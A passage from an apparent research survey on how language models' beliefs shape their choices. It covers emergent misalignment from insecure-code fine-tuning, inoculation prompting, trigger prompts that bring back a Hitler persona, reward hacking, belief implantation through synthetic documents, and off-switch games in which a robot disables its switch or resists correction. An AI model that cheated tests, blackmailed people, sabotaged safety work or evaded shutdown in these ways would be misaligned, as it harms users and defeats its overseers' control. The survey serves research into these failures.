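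For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers together. Different wordings of the same decision produced similar results. Among the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plot, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to acting at the probability each prompt called for. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act on a bet than on an equivalent instruction. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion, which would be a difference in the models' preferences.

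### Choosing experiments

Beliefs and choices also agreed well in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where evidence arrived over ten rounds. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched each of seven existing datasets for the best candidate, such as a protein, a catalyst or a set of reaction conditions. In each round, they proposed a batch of candidates and saw the results.

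Before each batch, a second language model read the first model's reasoning and estimated the probability that the first model gave to each ingredient being part of the best candidate. These estimates correlated at 0.76 with the ingredients the first model then selected. Akke and colleagues report that the second model often gave substantial probability to candidates the first model did not select, which suggests that it was not simply finding the chosen candidates in the text.

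However, close agreement is not always a good sign in this task. A good experimenter sometimes tests a candidate because she knows little about it, even if she doubts that it is the best. Her selections would then match her beliefs about the best candidate less closely than if she always tested the current favourite. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect a lack of exploration.

The models explored too little, although 92% of their reasoning texts mentioned exploring. When a model expressed a stronger intention to explore, it did not select candidates that were more unusual or further from those it had already tested. A tool that calculated which candidates were most uncertain helped somewhat. Akke and colleagues also left past results out of the prompt, so the model could learn about them only through the tool. It then selected more uncertain candidates, and its choices followed its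 intentions more closely.

Akke and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a lack of ability, not a failure to act on intentions. Consistent with this, explicitly instructing the models to explore did not help. The models had a belief about which candidate was best and a goal of learning more, but they were poor at judging which candidates would be informative. This differs from the case of the walk into a wall, where the model could report the fact it needed.

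The models' beliefs were not well founded either. A rational agent can't predict which way its next piece of evidence will move its estimate, because if it expected the estimate to fall, it would lower it now. These models' high estimates tended to fall and their low ones to rise, as happens when an agent overreacts to each new result. The pattern persisted when the researchers replaced the chemical names with cars, birds and trees, so chemical knowledge was not the cause. Errors in measuring beliefs can produce the same pattern, but Akke and colleagues corrected for them. Their models overreacted, while Llama underreacted late in its games, so a model can act in line with its beliefs and still revise them too much or too little.

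### Why the studies disagree

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies define agreement between belief and choice differently. Smolin and Wilder measure how well an observer can predict choices from a belief, while Sobotka and colleagues measure whether the choices earn as much as the belief would allow. Suppose a player's belief favours A in half of games and B in the other half. The player chooses A 95% of the time when its belief favours A, but chooses B only 60% of the time when its belief favours B. An observer who knows the belief would score 0.81 on Smolin and Wilder's measure, within the range they report for capable models, yet the player would take the worse action, given its belief, in 22.5% of games.

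Written reasoning probably matters too. Smolin and Wilder told the models to reason before every answer, and the models whose beliefs Akke and colleagues measured also reasoned first. The prompt for the repeated games allowed only a single-letter reply. If reasoning narrows the gap, as the grid study suggests, the models that replied with a letter should show a wider one.

A model's belief may also be specific to one run. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a case came from differences in the reasoning. The medical study collected probabilities and decisions in separate chats. A model might reach 30% in the probability chat and 50% in the decision chat, then act perfectly on the 50%. The decision would then reflect information missing from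 the stated 30%, and the model would fail the test without acting against a belief. In the biochemical study, the belief and the selection came from the same run, which makes them more likely to agree.

The kind of belief also differs. Smolin and Wilder infer beliefs from answers, so the beliefs they find must affect answers. A probe can detect information that the rest of the network hardly uses. Sobotka and colleagues reply that a simple probe reads only what later parts of the network could also read, and that acting on this information would take one comparison of payoffs. Their argument makes it reasonable to call the unused information a missed opportunity, but it doesn't make the information a belief in the sense Smolin and Wilder test.

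The strongest models in these studies mostly faced yes-or-no decisions. Sobotka and colleagues found that the belief-action gap largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions and reopened with three. To separate these explanations, an experiment could have a strong model play a game with several actions, where the best action depends on the opponent. It would ask for the belief and the action in the same run and in separate runs, each with and without written reasoning, and score how predictable the choices are and how many points they earn. If the gap appears only across separate runs, it comes from how it was measured. If the model still loses points in a single run after reasoning, and a reasonable range of preferences can't explain the loss, it is failing to act on what it believes.

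## The same rewarded behaviour under different descriptions

Measuring a finished model's beliefs and choices doesn't reveal how training produced them. To study how it did, researchers can train copies of a model on the same outputs but describe the situation differently to each copy. If the copies then behave differently on other tasks, the outputs alone can't explain the difference.

### Insecure code with and without a reason

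In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models, training the finished models further on a narrow set of examples. In these examples, users asked for programming help, and the assistant gave them code with security holes that they had not requested and that it did not mention. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time after this training, and 65% of the time when the prompts evoked a coding context. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

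Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but gave users a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains the insecure code without the need to assume malice.

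Bayes' rule shows why the reason for a behaviour could matter so much. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that an assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant puts a security hole in its code half the time, and an honest one does so once in a thousand times. One unrequested hole raises the probability of malice to 0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 83%. If the user asked for the hole, and both kinds of assistant would be equally likely to comply, the probability stays at 1%. Fine-tuning doesn't perform this calculation explicitly, but it could have a similar effect on a model that has already learned what kinds of characters write what kinds of code.

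### Requesting the bad behaviour during training

Developers can't always remove bad behaviour from their training data. In October 2025, two groups proposed asking for the behaviour in the training prompts, then leaving that request out when people use the model. Both called the method inoculation prompting.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. During training, they added the system prompt (an instruction that comes before the user's message) "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed this prompt, the model answered other questions in English, often in capitals. They then fine-tuned a model on the insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This model gave far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but it still wrote insecure code without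 the prompt.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model only on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only that test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained without the request. With two of the four prompts, it also did better than before training.

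Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the examples less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's behaviour in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this idea mathematically. Let π₀(y | x, C) be the probability that the model gives response y to request x in context C before fine-tuning, and let q(y | x) be the probability of that response in the behaviour that the training signal favours. Apart from a constant, the reward that training implicitly gives the response is proportional to

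log [q(y | x) / π₀(y | x, C)]

Suppose the training signal favours insecure code 90% of the time. If the model writes insecure code 1% of the time without the inoculation prompt, the expression equals log(0.9 / 0.01) = 4.5. If the prompt raises that rate to 80%, the expression falls to log(0.9 / 0.8) = 0.12, so the model has little left to learn.

On this account, the prompts that best elicit the behaviour before training should also protect best against learning it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between elicitation and protection in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, no prompt made the small Qwen model cheat before training, yet some still protected it from learning to cheat, so the account is incomplete.

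### Permission to exploit the score

Reward hacking is earning a reward without doing the intended task, such as by writing a program that exits before any test can fail. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied it in the reinforcement learning Anthropic uses to train its models. Models that learned to hack coding tasks also cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research. When the system prompt presented hacking as acceptable during training, the models still hacked, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues' summary.

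Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced this pattern with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that cheating was the way to pass. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did it in nearly 100% of attempts. Jose and Stastny then checked for other misbehaviour, such as blackmailing someone to prevent the use of a monitoring system, or framing a colleague so that the firm would expand its AI trading programme. Hacking without permission made the models more misaligned. Models with permission also learned to hack, but they behaved about as well on these checks as models that never learned to hack.

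Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation. The two replications used different training environments, and it isn't clear which difference mattered.

### A changed disposition or a changed belief

There are two main explanations for why the description matters. Training may change the model's policy or its outcome preferences, leaving it more disposed to harm people or cheat. Or it may change the model's beliefs about itself and its situation, such as what kind of assistant it is and whether its developers mind if it exploits the score.

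The simplest version of the disposition explanation is wrong, because the same insecure code made some models broadly misaligned but not others. A defender could say that the model learned a disposition tied to a context, such as writing insecure code when a teacher asks for it. Both explanations then predict good behaviour on the standard questions, but their predictions differ in other situations.

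| Situation | If training creates a disposition tied to context | If training changes beliefs about the model and its situation |
|---|---|---|
| The training examples are odd but harmless | The model learns only the odd behaviour | It misbehaves widely if the oddity suggests a bad character |
| A later prompt resembles the training prompt but means the opposite | It misbehaves | It behaves well |
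| The model already believes that hacking is acceptable, but the training prompt doesn't mention this | Misbehaviour spreads to other tasks | Misbehaviour doesn't spread |

Tan and colleagues tested the first situation by training models to express unusual but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still became somewhat misaligned, and the "malicious, evil" prompt greatly reduced the effect. This result favours the belief explanation, since the models had no harmful behaviour to copy.

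The content of the training prompt matters too. In the insecure code experiment, a prompt saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors protected it. A very similar prompt that said only that users often asked it for code did not. Wichers and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a small model to praise users' solutions to maths problems, all of which were correct. The model also learned to agree with wrong solutions. Prompts stating that the user was correct mostly reduced this tendency, while most prompts asking for praise did not. If the model knows that the user is right, its agreement is not evidence that it should agree with everyone.

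But small changes in wording sometimes had effects that are hard to explain as a change in belief. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. The Bob prompt worked about as well as an explicit instruction at preventing the model from learning to speak Spanish in general, while the Alice prompt had a weaker effect on capitals. The names have no such effect on a model that hasn't learned the associations. So inoculation can depend on what a model already expects, though that expectation could equally be a learned response to the name or a belief about Bob.

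### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

The second situation in the table gives much stronger evidence that dispositions can be tied to context. Dubiński and colleagues retested models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The GPT-4.1 models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the researchers presented the same questions as part of preparing class materials. The figure for GPT-4o was 0.3%, so the effect varies between models.

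Dubiński and colleagues found a more striking case with a dataset that never names Hitler but teaches a model to answer personal questions as he would. The training questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. After training, models that saw this instruction called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. The team then trained new copies with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of the ten copies, this nearly eliminated the Hitler answers when there was no system prompt. When the inoculation prompt was restored, the models claimed to be Hitler in nearly all their answers.

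The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates. A model that treated this instruction as information about its situation should have been less likely to play Hitler. The actual response looks more like a cached value attached to the words in the prompt. But the results varied widely between copies, and a different inoculation prompt worked much better, with the persona returning only when the test prompt closely resembled it.

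Bad behaviour can be limited to certain contexts even when nobody has offered an excuse for it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model behaved well on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for them as a Python string. Training on 10,000 good conversations after training on insecure code made such answers rare but did not eliminate them, much as maze agents kept some preference for their first goal.

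These triggers depend on more than matching words. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal activity they produced in Qwen2.5 models. Prompts that produced activity more like the inoculation prompt's brought back more of the suppressed behaviour. This similarity predicted the behaviour better than similarity of wording or meaning did, though the study didn't show that the internal activity caused the behaviour.

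*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used inoculation prompts that described the setting with an invented word. The researchers asked their models for synonyms and used the most common ones in new prompts. On tests close to the training tasks, the misalignment score rose from 0.21 with the default prompt to 0.51 with "quarantine", 0.43 with "simulation" and 0.38 with "sandbox". A model would behave this way if it had learned to respond to a group of related words, or if it believed it was in a simulation, where harmful advice has no real victims.

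A defender of the belief explanation could also say that the model learns to be a different character in each context, and that a Python template changes its beliefs about which character it is. That fits the broad misbehaviour that follows, which goes well beyond insecure code. But if even an instruction to do the opposite can trigger the character, calling the change a belief adds little, because the belief doesn't respond to the meaning of the prompt.

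Conditional misalignment may be weaker in the kind of training MacDiarmid and colleagues used. Their models reasoned before answering and learned from their own answers, whereas many of the fine-tuned models learned from answers that other models had written without reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences using deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions.

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers with the original inoculation prompt |
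|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, another model's answers | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1, its own answers | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, another model's answers | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, another model's answers and reasoning | 3.1% |

When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, harmless prompts and prompts with the opposite meaning no longer triggered misalignment. The reasoning may have helped DeepSeek because it gave an innocent explanation for each wrong answer, such as the user wanting one. But part of the improvement came without the reasoning, since the rate was only 6.3% when the researchers deleted it from the same training data. They did not test reinforcement learning itself.

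### Implanting a belief directly

Inoculation prompts change what a model reads while it learns a behaviour. Researchers can also try to change the model's beliefs without rewarding any particular action. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they train the model on thousands of artificial news articles, textbook pages and other documents that all treat a claim as true.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to implant 24 false claims in a Llama model, usually one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). The researchers then gave the model tasks where the claim mattered but nobody mentioned it, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The model generally acted on the implanted claims, except for the most implausible ones.

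The model also kept most of these beliefs when the researchers warned that its training had included something false, and when another model argued against them over several turns. Claims given only in a prompt affected its work in much the same way, but it often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training a model to accept claims in a prompt helped, but the beliefs still did not withstand repeated objections.

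The depth of an implanted belief depended on its plausibility. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when researchers asked it to find errors in a text. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted claims as true. Stricter probes, designed to separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, failed only on the most plausible claims. Their success on the other claims does not prove that the model disbelieved them, since artificial documents may leave traces in the model that are unrelated to truth.

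### Whether choices follow the implanted belief

The oven task tests whether a model uses a fact, but the model has no obvious reason to prefer one temperature to another. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) implanted beliefs about something a model might care about, which is what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) rewards. They did not state what the grader rewards in the prompt because the model might disbelieve it or suspect a test.

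The researchers' first attempts failed because implanting one belief changed the model's other beliefs. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then implanted the belief that European law required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply, so it adopted the style while still trying to please them. In later experiments, the researchers therefore implanted beliefs about opposing preferences. One copy learned that the grader wanted a feature and the users did not, and another learned the reverse. The difference between how often the two copies used the feature showed whose preferences mattered more.

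They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The model could finish one task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
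| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This resembles the devaluation test for rats, since the researchers changed what the model expected an action to earn. The late version's choices depended heavily on that expectation. It may have come to care more about the grader, or it may have become better at using implanted beliefs. Tests of coding style favour the first explanation, because the grader's influence tended to grow over the training run, while conflicts between users, leadership and European law produced little change. The method can't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training.

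Jose and Stastny tested the last situation in the table by implanting beliefs in a model. Before any reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described hacking favourably, defended this view when challenged and rated its own hacks more highly. If a change in belief explains inoculation, this model should have been able to learn to hack without becoming misaligned in other ways.

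Instead, it became more misaligned than the other hacking models, which had never read the documents. Its combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the others. Some of the difference existed before it learned to hack, mainly on the blackmail test, but it was still more misaligned when the researchers excluded that test.

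Jose and Stastny suggest that synthetic documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one. Llama had probably learned from its original training that cheating goes with other bad behaviour. To test this suggestion, they trained a fresh copy on documents saying that reward hackers judge ethical questions by consequences, a link the original model did not seem to make. After this copy learned to hack, it judged ethical questions this way much more often, so the implanted belief had influenced what it learned from later training.

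The model may also not have used the belief that hacking is acceptable when it did the coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues found that early versions of their models could state an implanted belief when asked but often failed to use it when doing tasks. The models improved when the researchers removed a tag from the start of each document and stopped mixing in ordinary web text. Jose and Stastny's main experiment kept both the tag and the web text. Their documents did lead the model to learn to hack sooner, but this could have happened just because the model knew which hacks to try.

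In the same experiment, permission to hack in the training prompt still reduced misalignment in the model that had read the documents, although one version of the prompt worked unreliably. The model's outputs already described hacking as acceptable, so the prompt must have done something that this stated belief did not. It may have activated the belief when the model hacked, or led the model to associate hacking with the prompt's wording. Dubiński and colleagues' results are a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

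## Assistants that treat human preferences as something to find out

When training changes a language model, it is hard to tell whether its beliefs or its goals changed. One design for AI assistants avoids this problem by keeping the goal fixed. The assistant always tries to do what a particular human prefers, and it uses everything it learns about her to update its beliefs about her preferences.

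*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced assistants that treat human preferences as something to find out. Such a robot should want people to get what they like, and use what it sees to learn what that is. By watching people in the morning, it can infer that they want coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself. Its preference over outcomes never changes, so its ranking of options, like Bea's, changes only when its beliefs do.

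In what researchers now call an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, both their actions and a quantity θ that describes the human's preferences. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities based on what the human does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally by remembering only the current situation and its beliefs about θ.

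The human also has a reason to teach the robot what she prefers. In one example, she makes two items of office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her, while one of each is worth 1. But a robot that saw her make two staples would make 90 more, worth 45.9, and one that saw her make one of each would make 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. A robot that assumed she was making what she liked best would misjudge her slightly, because she is choosing partly to inform it.

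### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether such a robot would let the human switch it off. The robot is considering an action but does not know how much the action is worth to the human. It can act without consulting her, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0.

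Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the human knows which value is correct and allows the action only if it is worth +10, waiting scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot waits because her decision reflects information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human always decides correctly, and is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

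The result changes if the human makes mistakes. The table adds a human who wrongly blocks 1% of good actions but never allows a bad one.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting immediately | Waiting for a perfect human | Waiting for a human who blocks 1% of good actions | With the imperfect human, the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 5.94 | Waits |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 8.91 | Waits |
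| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.80 | Waits |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 9.89 | Acts |

The robot stops deferring when the probability passes about 0.995, because the harm it expects to do by acting is then smaller than the benefit it expects to lose from her blocking good actions by mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The value of waiting, minus that of the best alternative, is

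Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises with the action's true value. P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to wait if it is uncertain and if her decisions depend strongly on the action's value. If her decisions were as unrelated to that value as a power cut caused by lightning, the first term would be zero. A toddler's decisions in a self-driving car on the way to preschool are close to this case, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that the car should not offer the child an off switch.

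*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) proves that, for any belief and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In the example above, the robot needs to know only the probability that the action is good, the sizes of the gain and the loss, and how often the human wrongly blocks or wrongly allows an action.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot permanently unsure. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

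### When the robot has little left to learn

The robot defers to the human only while it expects to learn something from them, and if it learns well, it will eventually have little left to learn. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites an article with that title on the website Arbital.

The robot may stop deferring even earlier if it can learn about her preferences in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.6, and the robot could check by reading her old letters, which give the right answer 99.9% of the time. Acting only if the letters indicate that the action is good has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.999 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.001 × 20 = 5.99, slightly more than the 5.94 from waiting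 for her imperfect decision. If she might switch the robot off before it finished reading, it would have a reason to disable the switch first, while it was still quite unsure what she wanted.

A robot in this position can be right not to defer, but only if its probability is correct. When the probability is 0.999, acting gives the human 0.08 more on average than waiting for her to decide. But if the robot assigns a probability of 0.999 when its evidence supports only 0.6, it gets her −2 on average by acting and gives up the 5.94 from waiting. Confidence about her preferences is also not enough, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, because she may know something about the world that the robot doesn't.

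Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how badly a robot can behave when its designers have made an error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. This robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the human tells it about θ changes its choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. In half of these cases, or 5% overall, the risky action is actually worth −50. This is an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the most the robot could ever gain.

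Carey then considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down when told to. The human can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one, for an average value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This works until the robot finds a way to avoid the situation in which the rule applies. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because then even a correctly programmed robot shuts down instead of doing something useful. Another option is to make the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot would have expected from continuing. That works if avoiding the shutdown button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit.

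The proofs about deference assume that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct, so they do not cover these cases. Carey's worked examples all use the sign error, but he says that, with trivial changes, they would show a wrong prior causing the same problems. A wrong model of the human can also make the robot stop deferring. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.9, and the robot thinks the human wrongly blocks 30% of good actions, when she actually blocks 1%. The robot scores waiting at 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3 and acting at 7, so it acts, although waiting would have been worth 8.91.

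As a possible safeguard, Milli and colleagues propose that the robot follow orders for a while and check whether its model predicts them accurately. Carey objects that a robot protected against some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has others. He would rather rely on one small, carefully verified shutdown mechanism than on a flawless prior and reward function. His examples show that the mechanism would also have to stop the robot from bypassing it.

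### The rule for learning from behaviour

A robot needs an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they want. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Stuart Armstrong argues that almost the whole problem lies in this assumption, and that choosing a prior over preferences achieves little by itself. Suppose the robot assumes that people know what they want and pursue it with only occasional random mistakes. If it gives someone heroin and she asks for more, it will conclude that she wanted heroin.

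The robot might start with a 10% probability that she truly wants heroin. It assumes that someone who wants it asks for it 95% of the time, and someone who doesn't asks 5% of the time. Her request raises the probability to 0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 68%. If the robot knows that almost anyone would ask for more after a first dose, it can expect that giving her one will lead to a request that raises its estimate, and that it can then earn an easy reward by supplying the drug.

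A commenter on Armstrong's post replied that the best policy in an assistance game could never rig the evidence like this. A consistent Bayesian can't predict which way its own belief will move. So a robot that knows everyone asks for more after a dose should treat the request as equally likely whether or not she truly wants heroin, and its estimate should stay at 10%. On this view, the error arises because an intelligent planner exploits a separate, cruder rule for learning preferences.

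Armstrong answers that the robot would not regard its actions as rigging, because the rule it was given treats a request as good evidence. The commenter accepts that a robot with a wrong model of people might try giving someone heroin, sincerely conclude that she loves it, and give her more. This reply rules out a consistent robot deliberately manipulating the evidence, but not an honest misreading that is just as harmful. To prevent such misreadings, designers need a realistic account of how human behaviour goes wrong, which is Armstrong's main point.

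Assistance games also normally assume that θ stays the same. If heroin changes what she wants, as months without smoking changed what the ex-smoker wanted, the robot's model cannot represent the change. The robot could only treat her earlier refusals or her later requests as mistakes.

The learning rule matters even when people behave perfectly rationally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a stack. The human wants one of two shapes. Shape A requires the next block to go beside the stack, while shape B needs one block beside it and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that she chooses at random among the moves that would be best if she were building alone. A block beside the stack is then certain if she wants A and has a probability of one half if she wants B. If the robot's probability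 for A was b, it becomes

b / (b + ½ × (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b starts at 0.3, it rises only to 0.46, so the robot still assigns B a higher probability and adds the block that completes B. Placing a block on top would not help the human either, because that rules out A. Whenever b is below one third, no move will get her shape A.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that expects a person to take its reaction into account. If she wanted B, she would place her block on top of the stack, because that could only mean B. When she places it beside the stack instead, the robot can conclude that she wants A. They prove that this resolves the uncertainty in a single step for a certain class of games, and they confirm it in a small block-building simulation.

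Their method depends on people choosing moves with the robot in mind. Suppose the robot correctly gives A a probability of 0.3, but the human ignores the robot and picks at random between the two moves that suit B. The new robot builds the wrong shape whenever she wants B and places her block beside the stack, which is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of the time. The original robot always builds B, so it is wrong 30% of the time. If the human chooses her moves to teach the robot, the new robot is always right. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the new robot is better even when people don't teach it, because it gives them more control over the result. That seems fair in this example, where the new robot makes correction possible at the risk of a small increase in errors.

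### Human preferences combined with machine beliefs

Suppose a robot has learned exactly what the human wants. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argues in *Policy Alignment* that it could still do things she would reject, because it judges the consequences of its plans by its own beliefs. He contrasts two ways of scoring a plan a, where s runs over the possible results:

value learning: Σ P_robot(s | a) × U_human(s)

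policy alignment: Σ P_human(s | a) × U_human(s)

Suppose a plan is worth +10 if it works and −20 if it fails. The robot gives it a 90% chance of working and the human gives it 50%, and there is no time to find out who is right. The robot calculates an expected value of 7 and goes ahead, although the human would have stopped the plan because its expected value by the human's estimate is −5.

The off switch doesn't protect her here. The robot knows that she would block the plan because she is pessimistic, so it would learn nothing new about her preferences from her veto. It values waiting at 0 and acting at 7, so it would act without waiting for her.

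A robot built for policy alignment would drop the plan. It would also not need to separate her beliefs from her preferences, because any two combinations of probabilities and utilities that rank all her options the same way also rank the robot's policies the same way.

One objection is that human beliefs are often worse than the machine's. A commenter pointed out that if a robot somehow knew the winning lottery numbers, it should buy the ticket even though its owner would think this a waste of money. Demski replies that the owner would be judging a policy rather than one purchase. She will approve a policy of buying whenever the robot is sure if she thinks its confidence about lottery tickets is usually justified, and otherwise she has good reason to want it to refrain.

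Demski acknowledges that a value-learning robot might know that people want a say in important decisions. In the example, it would hold back if being overruled were a loss of more than 7 to the human. But the robot would then treat overriding her veto as one more loss to weigh, and if it were confident enough, it could still overrule her. Policy alignment is also difficult, because the robot must estimate her beliefs, which may be inconsistent, and may have to ask what she would think of evidence that no human could understand. Demski also doesn't claim that she would always want to be obeyed. His proposal is more attractive when people have little evidence about how reliable the machine's forecasts are than when they have checked many of them.

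### Learning from people who are mistaken

An assistant that uses its own forecasts to help someone get what she wants must still separate her beliefs from her preferences. If she walks to a restaurant that is closed, for example, the assistant should infer that she likes its food and didn't know it was shut.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers people's preferences from their choices. It compares many possible people, each with different preferences, beliefs and degrees of impatience, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each one is given the observed choices. It models impatience as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1 / (1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which feels like only $55. She also prefers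 $110 in 31 days, which feels like $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which feels like $3.23, but when the thirtieth day comes she will switch to the $100.

The program analysed simulated people's choices of where to eat. One person took a long route to a vegetarian café instead of the direct one, which passed a doughnut shop. When the program was not given her beliefs, its two main explanations, besides random error, were that she might have been avoiding temptation or might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Forty human volunteers who saw the same route gave similar explanations.

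Another person bought doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, because the detour suggested that she saw the doughnuts as a temptation. A version that did not model impatience inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 human judges, 54% chose the café, with a reported margin of error of 7 points, which is weak evidence that most people would make the same inference as the program. Agreement with the judges would not prove the inference correct, since they could not know what she really wanted either.

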